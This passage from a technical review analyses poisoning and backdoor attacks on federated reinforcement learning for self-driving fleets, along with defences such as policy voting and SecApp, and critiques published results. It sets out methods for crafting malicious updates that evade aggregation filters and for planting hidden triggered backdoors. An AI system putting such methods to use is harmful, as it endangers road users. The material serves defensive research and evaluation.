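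Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 30 simulated agents, 30 per cent of them malicious, on three tasks. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and the highest reward is 500. In Lunar Lander it chooses among four engine commands to land a spacecraft, and a reward of 200 counts as success. Inverted Pendulum is also a balancing task, but the agent chooses the exact force, and the highest reward is 1,000.

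On Cart Pole, the reward under FedPG-BR fell from 500 to 101.4. It fell only to 242.6 when the attackers knew just their own agents' updates and the aggregation rule, so hiding the honest updates reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On Lunar Lander, the reward under median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The server's filter also failed when the attack began halfway through training.

Fang and colleagues compared the Normalized attack with four others: random actions, random noise, a distance-based attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and one that treats each parameter separately. Only the Normalized attack seriously damaged FedPG-BR, and it did so on all three tasks. Each reward is an average over only ten test runs, but a fall from a perfect 500 to about 100 is hard to attribute to chance.

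They also added random noise to the rewards to imitate agents in different surroundings, and FedPG-BR's reward under attack fell below 100. The noise creates only mild heterogeneity, because the cart still moved the same way for every agent. The movement of cars on dry and icy roads would differ much more.

### Several policies and a vote

With a single shared policy, any malicious update that gets past the filter affects every vehicle. Fang and colleagues propose training several policies that never merge:

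1. The server divides the agents into K separate groups, for instance by a fixed calculation on their identity numbers.
2. Each group trains its own policy, using an aggregation rule such as the median or FedPG-BR.
3. After training, every vehicle carries all K policies. Each policy proposes an action for the current observation, and the vehicle takes the one with the most votes.

When an action is continuous, such as a steering angle, votes rarely match exactly, so the vehicle takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the K proposals.

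The idea of defending by vote comes from image classification. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains many classifiers, each on a random subset of participants, and has the classifiers vote on each label. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate groups of participants and a majority vote, again for labels. Fang and colleagues extended the approach to actions, including continuous ones.

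In tests with five groups, voting restored FedPG-BR's reward on Cart Pole under the Normalized attack from 101.4 to 500. On Inverted Pendulum with randomly acting agents, it raised the reward under trimmed mean from 152.7 to 1,000. On Cart Pole, voting still worked when 40 per cent of agents were malicious, and with three or seven groups instead of five. It failed when the groups used FedAvg, because a few malicious agents could then ruin every group's policy.

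### What the vote guarantees

The theorem for separate choices, such as left or right, gives the number of malicious agents that cannot change the winning action:

n′ = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋

Here v₁ is the number of groups that would vote for the winning action without an attack, and v₂ is the number that would vote for the runner-up. The term t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

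The proof assumes that one malicious agent can take over its group's policy completely. At worst, the group then moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. A malicious agent belongs to only one group, so n′ agents can narrow the gap by at most 2n′. With five groups and two possible actions, this gives:

| Vote without an attack | Malicious agents tolerated |
|---|---|
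| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

Fang and colleagues' main experiments had nine malicious agents, but the theorem covers at most two. Nine malicious agents assigned at random to five groups of six usually end up in four or all five groups, and the theorem treats any group with a malicious agent as compromised. The good results therefore apply only to the attacks they tried and don't rule out a better attack with the same nine agents.

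The robust rules inside the groups must have provided much of the protection, yet the same rules failed when all 30 agents trained one policy. Perhaps the attack damaged the five policies in different ways, so that they rarely made the same mistake at the same moment. Fang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Certifying against nine malicious agents would take 18 or 19 unanimous groups, depending on how ties are resolved. In a fleet of 30, most of those groups would have one or two members, too few for a robust rule to work. Larger groups reduce the certified share, which is roughly one half divided by the number of agents per group. A fleet of a million cars would need 201 unanimous groups to cover 100 malicious cars, the realistic maximum by Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate, and each car would have to run 201 policies.

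A car on the road has access only to the votes after any attack, while the formula uses the votes before it. This doesn't matter when the vote is unanimous, because if all five groups agree and at most two agents are malicious, at least three groups are clean and would have won the vote anyway. The car could therefore calculate how well protected each decision is as it drives.

However, the certificate guarantees only that the attack has not changed the action. If the honest groups all learned to brake too late, the certified action may still be to brake too late. Honest agents whose policies go wrong also count towards the limit, as Fang and colleagues point out, and so do fake vehicles. With five groups, the guarantee no longer holds once an attacker has an agent in three of them, so the server must prevent anyone from registering enough fake vehicles to reach that many groups.

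### Steering by geometric median

For continuous actions, the second theorem limits how far an attack can move the chosen action. If n′ malicious agents number fewer than half the groups, then

‖Φ(s) − Φ′(s)‖ ≤ 2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′)

Φ(s) is the action the vehicle would take in situation s without an attack, and Φ′(s) is its action under attack. The number w is the greatest distance between Φ(s) and any group's proposal before the attack, so it measures how much the clean policies disagree. With five groups, the limit is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two.

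Suppose each policy proposes a heading for a car, and all five clean proposals lie within 1 degree of the chosen one. The theorem then allows an error of 6 degrees. At 25 metres per second, a car heading 6 degrees off course drifts 2.6 metres sideways in one second, which is most of a motorway lane. If the clean proposals lie up to 3 degrees from the chosen one, the theorem allows an error of 18 degrees, which gives little assurance of safety.

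For a single number, such as a heading, the geometric median of five proposals is the middle one. Even if two of the five are malicious, the middle one lies within the range of the three clean proposals, so the error is at most w rather than 6w. In the first example that means 1 degree, or 0.44 metres of drift in a second. The 6w limit matters when an action combines several numbers, such as steering and acceleration. The result then also depends on how the designer weighs a degree of steering against a unit of acceleration.

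Inverted Pendulum, the only continuous task in these experiments, has a single-number action, so the experiments don't test the combined case. They do show that the way the car merges the proposals matters, because attacks succeeded again when Fang and colleagues replaced the geometric median with a plain or trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues attribute the trimmed mean's failure to its treating each coordinate separately, but this can't be the reason when there is only one coordinate. If the trimmed mean removed just one value at each end, two bad groups with values at the same end would have left one bad value in the average.

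### Splitting the vote

*When to Intervene?* (October 2026) describes an attack in which malicious agents build their updates only from moments when the current policy gives several actions similar probabilities. They push the policy towards a fixed action at these moments, then scale the whole update to the size of an honest one. Different groups get different target actions, so the vote tends to split.

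The experiment used 30 agents in five groups of six, with two malicious agents in every group. On Lunar Lander, with FedPG-BR in each group, the attack cut rewards in three test conditions from 228.6, 211.9 and 245.4 to 80.5, 74.4 and −125.2, respectively. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the setup is well outside what the certificate covers.

The attackers acted at only 5.7 per cent of moments on average, but lowered the lander's score by 219 points, compared with 27 when the malicious agents attacked at every moment. Attacking at a similar number of random moments lowered it by 116 points on average, although random choice did more harm in one of the three conditions. The attackers didn't need to see other agents' updates or know the aggregation rule. They chose targets by group, but an agent could probably recognise its fellow members from the shared policy they receive.

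In the worst condition, the share of decisions with a tie for first place rose from 7.9 to 38.0 per cent. In one run, the vote at step 27 was two for firing the main engine, two for doing nothing and one for a side engine. The tie went to doing nothing. The lander missed its chance to slow down, and about 200 steps later it tipped over and crashed.

Voting often reduced the damage in these tests, but sometimes increased it. The table shows the average reward lost to the attack in Lunar Lander and Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upright. A negative number means the reward was higher with the attack.

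| Aggregation rule | Lunar Lander, one policy | Lunar Lander, five policies | Acrobot, one policy | Acrobot, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 |
| Median | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 |
| FedAvg | −57 | 80 | 351 | 121 |

These averages cover three runs each, so the small differences mean little. On Cart Pole, which has only two actions, the attack lowered the reward by just 9 points out of 500 when each group used the median. On a continuous version of Lunar Lander, it sometimes lowered the reward and sometimes raised it.

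The same paper tested detectors that track updates over many rounds to catch attackers. The more sensitive detector flagged about 98 per cent of malicious updates, but it also rejected 23 to 32 per cent of honest ones. Those false rejections lowered the reward to 89 per cent of normal when nobody was attacking, and in one condition the attack still reduced the reward by 82 points.

### From one safe action to a safe journey

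A certificate for one vote covers only that decision. A car that decides ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute drive. If every vote along the route is certified, the attack can't change how the car drives. But if only 99.9 per cent are certified, about six decisions remain open to attack, and those may be the ones that matter. Once an attack changes an action, the car can also reach situations that the clean policy would never have met, where the earlier certificates don't apply.

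*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls such weak points bottleneck states. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, and assumes that an attacker may have replaced some of them. The method divides the recordings into as many as 50 parts, trains a policy on each and lets the policies vote. One certificate gives the number of recordings an attacker could corrupt without changing a particular action, such as braking for a pedestrian. Another gives the lowest total reward the attacker could cause over a whole run.

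To find that lowest total, the method follows every action that an attacker could force at each step, and every path that results. This quickly takes a lot of computation, since 20 steps with two possible actions each already give about a million paths. The calculation also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true in traffic because other drivers react differently from one occasion to the next.

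Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over the last few moments, so that one contested moment would matter less. This helped in the game Freeway, where good actions change slowly. In a simulated highway task, voting on each moment separately was often better because the right action can change abruptly. A car that included earlier votes for keeping its speed might brake late for a sudden obstacle.

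*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise offers one guarantee for expected total reward and another for single actions. The single-action guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. If that is 99.9 per cent, adding up the 0.1 per cent chance of failure over 6,000 actions gives no useful guarantee for the drive. The total-reward guarantee covers the whole run, but only on average.

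Voting can create a danger that none of the policies has alone. Suppose three policies would pass an obstacle on the left and two on the right, and either route is safe. An attacker who controls one of the three can switch the majority from left to right and back as the car approaches. Each steering command belongs to a safe route, but the car may hit the obstacle while changing between routes. Cars could reduce this risk by keeping to a chosen route for several seconds, but they would then react more slowly when traffic changes.

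### What several policies cost

Running five small networks adds little computation. Five sets of the networks in Liang and colleagues' model cars would take less than 2 megabytes. With large camera or language models, five sets could exceed the on-board computer's memory or delay braking. A fleet that keeps learning also has to send every vehicle all five policies at each release, although each vehicle helps train only one.

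Splitting the fleet also reduces the benefit of learning together. Fan and colleagues' result for honest fleets implies that each agent needs about 2.9 times as much data in a group of six as in a single fleet of 30. Fang and colleagues saw no loss of reward from splitting, but their tasks were simple and each agent had 5,000 or 10,000 trajectories. Their policies also trained separately and then chose actions by vote, which can put a vehicle in situations that none of the policies encountered in training.

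Voting is most likely to lose what the fleet learns from rare experience. If only two cars in a fleet ever drive on ice, at most two of the five groups can learn from them. The other three groups have no data from ice, and if they agree on the wrong action, they outvote any that have. This can happen without an attacker, and the certificate would still count the result as a success because nobody tampered with the vote.

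## A highway simulation of attacks and defences

Most of the experiments described so far used balancing poles, simulated landers or maze robots. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning on simulated cars that must stop when the traffic ahead brakes. They compared twelve aggregation rules, including their own, SecApp, and reported that cars trained with SecApp did not crash under any of the attacks. Some of their figures are hard to reconcile with the method they describe, so the result needs independent replication.

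### HighwayDT, a model of a Baltimore motorway

Zhang and colleagues recorded traffic on a stretch of Interstate 695 in Baltimore with drones and used the recordings to build HighwayDT, which they call a digital twin, meaning a simulation based on data about a real system and updated to match it. HighwayDT combines the existing simulators SUMO, which moves the traffic, and CARLA, which models the vehicles and the road in three dimensions. A standard formula for how drivers follow one another, fitted to real data, controls the other cars.

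A digital twin lets researchers poison a policy and watch the result without hurting anyone. They can also automatically vary the starting positions, manoeuvres and sensor noise to produce thousands of emergencies that rarely occur in real driving.

Each test puts five cars in a row. The leader brakes to a stop, and the last car brakes at around 6 metres per second squared. The three cars between them use the shared policy and must stop without hitting anything. The policy receives the eight numbers described earlier and chooses an acceleration between −12 and +3 metres per second squared, but it can't steer. Most road cars can't brake at 12 metres per second squared even on dry tarmac, and the simulated cars are only 3 metres long, so the task is somewhat easier than it would be with real cars.

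Ten agents each train in their own variation of the twin, and two are malicious by default. Each agent runs a batch of 512 trajectories in each of 2,000 rounds, or over a million trajectories per agent. A real car could not make a million emergency stops, so this kind of training has to take place in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues checked the twin by comparing samples of following distances in HighwayDT with real ones, and found a small difference. But they trained and tested the policies in the same simulator, so an error in tyre grip, for example, would affect both and go unnoticed. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a link between SUMO and CARLA as a foundation for a digital twin, and contrasts the orderly driving in such simulations with chaotic real traffic. Keeping a twin up to date is also hard because,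 according to *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (2026), it means using a limited radio link to continuously reconstruct what the vehicles perceive.

### How SecApp merges updates

SecApp has two thresholds, a distance ψ and a multiplier λ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1 and 10. Each round has five steps:

1. The server forms a majority-consistent set. An update belongs to it if it lies within ψ of more than half of all the updates.
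2. Within this set, the server picks the update closest to the set's average. This is the central update, c.
3. The server compares every agent's update with μ′, the merged update from the previous round. It accepts update gᵢ if ‖gᵢ − μ′‖ ≤ λ‖c − μ′‖.
4. It averages the accepted updates.
5. It improves the policy in several small steps, using the average and some trajectories of its own to reduce variance. On average there are 16 steps with 32 trajectories each.

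Most of this comes from FedPG-BR, whose strict filter also looks for a majority and a central update. The comparison with the previous round is new.

In the toy fleet, eight honest cars send updates from 0.2 to 1.6 in steps of 0.2, and two malicious cars send −0.6. With ψ = 1, the majority-consistent set contains only the honest cars. Their average is 0.9, so the central update is 0.8 (1.0 is equally close). If the previous merged update was 0.7, the central one is 0.1 away from it. The server accepts every update within ten times that distance of 0.7, from −0.3 to 1.7, which excludes the malicious cars. The new merged update is 0.9.

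If the previous merged update was 0.5 instead, the central update is 0.3 away from it, and the server accepts every update from −2.5 to 3.5. This range includes the malicious cars' updates. The first step had excluded those cars, but the published third step considers all the agents again, so the merged update falls to 0.6. How strict SecApp is therefore depends on how far the central update has moved since the last round.

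### Results under attack

With no attack, all twelve rules produced policies that avoided every collision. Zhang and colleagues then used eight main attacks. Random sends noise, and Trim targets the median and the trimmed mean. History sends enlarged copies of old updates. MPAF, from Cao and Gong, drags the policy towards a bad one that the attacker has chosen, and FTI is a less conspicuous version. MinMax and MinSum stay within the spread of the honest updates. The adaptive attacker knows every update and the server's rule. The table gives the no-collision rate, in per cent, for six of the rules under the first seven attacks:

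| Attack | FedAvg | Median | Krum | FLTrust | FedPG-BR | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trim | 14.97 | 7.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| History | 8.43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MPAF | 10.91 | 100 | 13.26 | 8.55 | 100 | 100 |
| FTI | 12.47 | 14.01 | 11.02 | 12.89 | 10.14 | 100 |
| MinMax | 12.73 | 100 | 1.69 | 10.24 | 13.76 | 100 |
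| MinSum | 10.29 | 13.77 | 9.49 | 8.35 | 14.19 | 100 |

Under the adaptive attack, ten of the eleven other rules fell to between 7 and 15 per cent, while SecApp stayed at 100 per cent. An agent on its own reached 89.46 per cent. Joining a fleet raised that rate to 100 per cent if the defence worked, but could cut it to about 10 per cent if the defence failed.

In one recorded example, the cars kept between 4.8 and 20 metres apart and slowed smoothly to a halt under FedAvg with honest agents. After the adaptive attack, the leader braked abruptly and the car behind it kept accelerating until they collided.

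SecApp also scored 100 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the agents malicious, but its score dropped sharply once most were malicious. It remained effective with fleets of 10 to 40 agents and with larger networks. Merging took 10 seconds over 2,000 rounds, compared with 48 for FLTrust. However, SecApp's first step compares every pair of updates. Ten agents make 45 pairs and a million cars would make about 500 billion, so Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximate search for large fleets. They also tested three backdoor attacks, covered in the next section.

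In the main comparison, every result is either 100 per cent or below 15 per cent. The test evidently separates policies that have learned to brake from policies that haven't, but it can't rank the good ones. A defence that allowed an attack to delay braking slightly might still score 100 per cent.

### The choice of thresholds

Much of SecApp's performance depends on its comparison with the previous round. A version that omitted this comparison and averaged the majority-consistent set scored below 30 per cent under seven of the eight attacks. A version that omitted the majority filter failed under three of them.

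The comparison only works if λ is right. These are the no-collision rates, in per cent, for four of the attacks:

| Attack | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 11.23 | 17.89 | 100 | 100 | 33.26 |
| MinMax | 13.89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MinSum | 18.76 | 15.43 | 100 | 22.54 | 18.49 |
| Adaptive | 20.32 | 100 | 100 | 34.72 | 23.29 |

Of the five values, only a value of 10 withstood all eight attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried four values of ψ, and only ψ = 1 withstood all eight. At ψ = 0.1, the server discarded so many honest updates that the rate fell to 82.14 per cent even without an attack. At ψ = 5, the rate fell to 34.60 per cent under the MinSum attack.

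The main results use the only pair of thresholds that passed, and they come from the same attacks used to test those thresholds. An operator would have to choose the thresholds without knowing which attack to expect. The right ψ also depends on the length of the updates, which changes with the reward and the task. When Zhang and colleagues applied SecApp to deciding which files mobile base stations should store, they set ψ to 5, a value that fails in the highway simulation.

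They also tried a version of SecApp that adjusts λ during training, and it scored 100 per cent under the two attacks they report. But the formula hardly moves λ, which settles between 8 and 10 as long as the central update stays within a distance of 1 of the previous merged update. The result therefore doesn't show that SecApp can find a good value by itself.

### Figures that do not fit the method

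In the table above, SecApp's score of 100 per cent under MinMax with λ = 1,000 is puzzling. A MinMax update lies no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other. With λ at 1,000, SecApp could reject it only if two honest updates were about a thousand times as far apart as the central update is from the previous merged one. In practice the server would accept every update, and SecApp would become a plain average, which scored only 12.73 per cent under MinMax. The code may apply the third step only to the majority-consistent set, but this wouldn't explain the result, because averaging that set directly gave 26.53 per cent.

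The result for a rule called FABA raises a similar doubt. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average until it has removed as many updates as there are malicious agents. In the Random attack, each of the roughly 134,000 parameters gets a random number with a standard deviation of 100, so a malicious update has a length of about 37,000. Honest updates are mostly within a distance of 1 of each other. FABA should have easily removed the two malicious updates, but its no-collision rate was 14.54 per cent.

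The published formula for a collision is also incomplete. It compares the stopping distances of the leader and the last car with the length of a car, but omits the starting gaps and everything the three learned cars do. Used alone, it would give every policy the same score.

The code may differ from the description, or results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. The tables give a single figure for each case, with no spread, so readers can't tell which. Some of the competing rules may have failed for reasons unrelated to their design. Zhang and colleagues promise to release HighwayDT when their paper is accepted, which would let others check. The same group's earlier article, *Synergizing AI and Digital Twins for Next-Generation Network Optimization, Forecasting, and Security* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also reports a no-collision rate of 100 per cent in a driving case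 study, but this isn't independent confirmation.

The adaptive attack is weaker than its name suggests, because it did not adapt to the server's rule. SecApp accepted only 0.1 per cent of the attack's malicious updates. An attacker who knows every update and the rule could get a malicious update accepted every time, for instance by copying the central update and shifting it a little. Zhang and colleagues also did not try the Normalized attack, which did the most damage to FedPG-BR in Fang and colleagues' tests.

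### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that if fewer than half the agents are malicious, SecApp's training approaches a stationary point, up to a fixed error. For a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most

(a term that shrinks with more rounds) + 16ψ² + 512σ²V/B

where σ, V and the batch size B mean the same as they did for FedPG-BR. The last two terms don't shrink, however long training lasts.

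At ψ = 1, the term 16ψ² equals 16. The theorem also requires ψ = 2σ√(V/B), which makes the last term 128ψ², or 128. Together, these terms allow the gradient a squared length of 144, or a length of 12. By comparison, SecApp's first step can exclude an update for being just over 1 away from the others. Zhang and colleagues don't give the gradient's length at the start of training. If it was below 12, the bound would hold even for an untrained policy.

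Larger batches would tighten the bound, since ψ² is proportional to 1/B. Reducing the 144 to 0.01 would take batches 14,400 times as large, or more than 7 million trajectories per agent in every round.

The experiments may not satisfy the theorem's conditions anyway. If d is the distance between the central update and the previous merged one, the theorem needs

λ ≤ (ψ − d)/d

With ψ = 1 and λ = 10, d can be at most 1/11, or about 0.09, but the method does not enforce this limit. If d were 0.5, λ could be no higher than 1, and four of the eight attacks succeeded at that setting. The proof also makes the same assumption about importance weights as FedPG-BR. That assumption is harder to meet here because the parameter list gives 1,500 steps, apparently for each trajectory. Over that many steps, a difference of 1 per cent per action produces a weight of about 3 million.

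The theorem therefore explains little of SecApp's success on the highway. The evidence for that is the experiments.

### Zero crashes in 50,000 scenarios

Zhang and colleagues tested each policy in over 50,000 scenarios. A policy that never crashed in that many trials could still have a nonzero crash rate. If the true rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − p)^50,000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/50,000, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate is below 0.006 per cent, or one in 16,700. The tables give the score as 100.0 per cent, which could be rounded up from a result with as many as 24 crashes, but the text describes the score as perfect. The calculation here uses an exact formula because the usual Gaussian approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few, as *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out.

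That is a strong result for a single policy in emergency stops, though perhaps not strong enough for a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each made one such stop a month, a crash rate of 0.006 per cent would mean six crashes a month.

The limit applies only to the kind of scenario that HighwayDT generates, in which cars in one lane all brake to a halt. It doesn't cover pedestrians, ice or cars cutting in from the side. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues note in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* that hazards can arise in a potentially infinite number of scenarios, which makes this kind of testing difficult for any driverless car. The 50,000 scenarios are also variations on one situation, so they may carry less information than 50,000 independent ones. Zhang and colleagues mention that some scenarios end in a crash whatever the middle cars do, and they exclude those that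 break the laws of nature. This is fair when comparing rules, but they don't give the number excluded, and real cars can still face crashes they can't avoid.

To find out how often SecApp lets a bad policy through, researchers would have to repeat the training, because adding scenarios only tests a policy that training has already produced. The main comparison has eight attacks and apparently one training run for each. If these attacks were a random sample of what attackers might do, the defence's success against all eight would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The runs with other fleet sizes and networks add some reassurance, but they repeat the same eight attacks.

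### Where the 99.95 per cent comes from

Zhang and colleagues write that a driving policy needs a no-collision rate of at least 99.95 per cent in validation before it is ready for use, but neither of the two sources they cite for this figure contains it. SecApp meets the threshold, while the competing methods under attack do not.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published the guidance *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* in 2017. The guidance sets no pass mark. In it, NHTSA calls the guidance "entirely voluntary" and explains that no single standard exists for measuring how a company deals with each aspect of safety. NHTSA is now preparing updated guidance to replace it.

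The other is a web page, Mercedes-Benz's *Safety First for Automated Driving (SaFAD)* (2019), which introduces a white paper by eleven companies. The page lists twelve principles, such as recording relevant data when an incident occurs, and gives no percentage. The companies call the white paper "non-binding" in Audi's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*, so it couldn't impose a requirement anyway. The white paper's abstract, in BMW Group's copy, sets a different kind of goal, a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving should be safer overall than the average human driver. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used the same goal to get approval for its first system that drives without constant supervision.

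A no-collision rate also means little without a description of the scenarios. At 99.95 per cent, one scenario in 2,000 ends in a crash. That might be respectable for extreme emergencies, but if the scenarios were ordinary trips, a person making two a day would crash about once every three years.

### Drones and fleets without a server

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of SecApp. They have shown it to be robust only for highway driving and for file storage at base stations, and don't know how it would perform for drones. A drone moves in three dimensions and can't simply brake to a halt in every emergency, so the highway scores are weak evidence for drones. SecApp also needs a central server to compare the updates, store the last merged one and run trajectories of its own. In a group of drones that exchange updates only with their neighbours, no single machine could do all this.

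## Backdoors that act only in chosen situations

A successful attack in the main highway comparison produced a policy that crashed in more than 85 per cent of test scenarios, so ordinary testing would expose it. A backdoor is harder to find because the policy drives well until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one trip in a million and always causes a crash. These crashes would hardly change the average return, and a test of 50,000 random trips would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. But a fleet of 100,000 cars making two trips a day each would encounter the trigger about every five days, and an attacker who can stage it could cause a crash without waiting for it to occur by chance.

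A trigger can be a naturally occurring situation rather than an artificial mark. *SPA* (2025), a study of backdoors in federated learning, describes earlier attacks whose triggers were unaltered examples that had particular content or were rare. On the road, the trigger might be a motorcycle overtaking on the wrong side in heavy rain. Uncompromised cars seldom encounter such a situation, so their updates do little to correct what an attacker has trained the policy to do in it.

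### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a feature of a single observation, such as the yellow sticker on a stop sign mentioned earlier. On a robot with several sensors, an attacker may be able to change the camera image but not the other readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) presents a way to design printable triggers for this case. On a real TurtleBot3 robot, these triggers worked better than earlier backdoor attacks.

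Another agent's behaviour can also be the trigger, in which case the attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors. *BAFFLE* (2022) cites an attack on a learned traffic-control system in which a malicious car activates the backdoor by accelerating or braking. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), any opponent who knows the trigger, even one who did not plant the backdoor, can train a small extra network to choose the best moment to use it. The victim must be able to see the behaviour, however. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) addresses teams whose members cannot always observe one another.

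A trigger can also be a sequence in which no single moment looks unusual. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes a trigger made from a pattern in an opponent's behaviour over space and time. The attack succeeded in 91.6 per cent of cases in a simulated combat game and changed normal performance by only 3.7 per cent. Yu, Yan and Liu planted the backdoor in one member of a team, whose actions then harmed the others. In FRL, the merged policy could spread the backdoor to every vehicle.

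Sequences of actions are hard to test exhaustively. If the car ahead can brake, hold its speed or accelerate in each tenth of a second, there are 59,049 possible sequences in one second.

### How BACKDOORL, BadRL and MARNet work

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, studied contests between two simulated figures, in which an action by one activates a backdoor in the other. The attacker plants it in three steps:

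1. Train one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible.
2. Record contests in which the victim follows the winning policy until its opponent shows the trigger, then switches to the losing one.
3. Train a single network to imitate these recordings. The network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the trigger has ended.

The trigger was standing still for a short time. The table shows the percentage of contests the victim won. The last column gives the result after Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the policy further on normal contests.

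| Contest | No backdoor | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger | Trigger after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Sumo | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 22.5 |

In three of the four contests, the victim's win rate without the trigger showed almost no sign of the backdoor. In the two-legged Run to Goal contest, the trigger reduced the share of matches the victim lost from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, because most matches with the trigger ended in a tie. The attacker in this study trained the whole policy, which is far more control than one member of a fleet has.

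In *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attacker ranks training situations by how much they matter for learning and adds triggers only to the most critical ones. Poisoning just 0.003 per cent of training steps was enough to do substantial damage on standard test tasks.

The MARNet backdoor attack targets teams of cooperating agents. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) lists MARNet's three parts as a trigger, poisoned actions and altered rewards. Together they can teach an agent that the attacker's chosen action earns a reward whenever the trigger is present.

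A compromised vehicle is well placed to plant such a backdoor. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes an attacker who looks at completed trajectories before deciding what to poison, and proves that the backdoor becomes both effective and inconspicuous in the limit. In FRL, every vehicle records whole trajectories before it computes an update, so a malicious one can choose what to poison in the same way each round.

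### Backdoors on the simulated highway

Zhang and colleagues adapted all three attacks to their highway simulation. The malicious agents trained on false observations and rewards so that they would take a harmful action when the trigger appeared. The table gives the attack success rate for each aggregation rule as a percentage.

| Rule | BACKDOORL | BadRL | MARNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 89.45 | 81.67 | 90.12 |
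| Median | 5.62 | 9.89 | 6.17 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.21 | 8.47 | 9.28 |
| Krum | 77.84 | 3.11 | 62.95 |
| FoolsGold | 4.23 | 5.56 | 7.34 |
| FABA | 8.56 | 73.29 | 5.89 |
| FLTrust | 9.78 | 6.43 | 7.16 |
| FLAIR | 66.54 | 8.99 | 6.78 |
| FedPG-BR | 7.12 | 8.76 | 5.33 |
| FLAME | 6.89 | 69.84 | 9.47 |
| DeepSight | 8.23 | 9.05 | 6.78 |
| SecApp | 3.45 | 3.12 | 2.89 |

SecApp kept all three attacks below 5 per cent, but five older rules (the median, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FedPG-BR and DeepSight) also kept them below 10 per cent. The ten robust rules other than SecApp failed in only 6 of 30 combinations of rule and backdoor. They failed more often, in 42 of 80 combinations, against the eight main untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the policy worse.

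One likely reason is that nobody designed these backdoors to pass a filter. The attackers trained on false data without controlling how far their updates lay from honest ones, whereas MinMax and MinSum control that distance. FedPG-BR, for instance, stopped all three backdoors but failed against MinMax and MinSum. Zhang and colleagues' Adaptive attack, which assumes an attacker who knows the server's rule, was untargeted. The table therefore doesn't show how a backdoor designed to get past SecApp would perform.

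Adapting the attacks to the highway task may also have weakened them. BACKDOORL relies on a network that can store the trigger in memory, but the published highway network has no memory and receives only the current eight numbers. It also has no camera, so the trigger would have to be some combination of gaps, speeds and accelerations. Zhang and colleagues don't say which triggers they used.

It is also unclear whether these backdoors were hidden. Under FedAvg, the no-collision rate fell to between 13.5 and 27.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of ordinary driving. If they are right, the policies crashed in most ordinary tests, which any developer would have noticed. If the test scenarios instead contained the triggers, the table has no measure of ordinary driving. The table also doesn't show how often a policy without a backdoor takes the attacker's chosen action.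 If that happens 3 per cent of the time anyway, SecApp may have stopped the attacks completely.

### Dividing a backdoor among agents

Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, split a backdoor among several malicious agents so that no single policy contains all of it. In their setup, agents share policies without a server and average the probabilities that these policies give to each action.

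In a maze, for example, an attacker that trains with an extra obstacle across the shortest path learns to take a detour and passes on this habit, but its policy looks suspicious because it avoids a clear path. If two attackers each train with half of the obstacle, both can still get past it, so their policies look almost normal. An honest agent that learns from both still takes the detour. In the general method, each attacker hides its part of the trigger in a different set of observation components.

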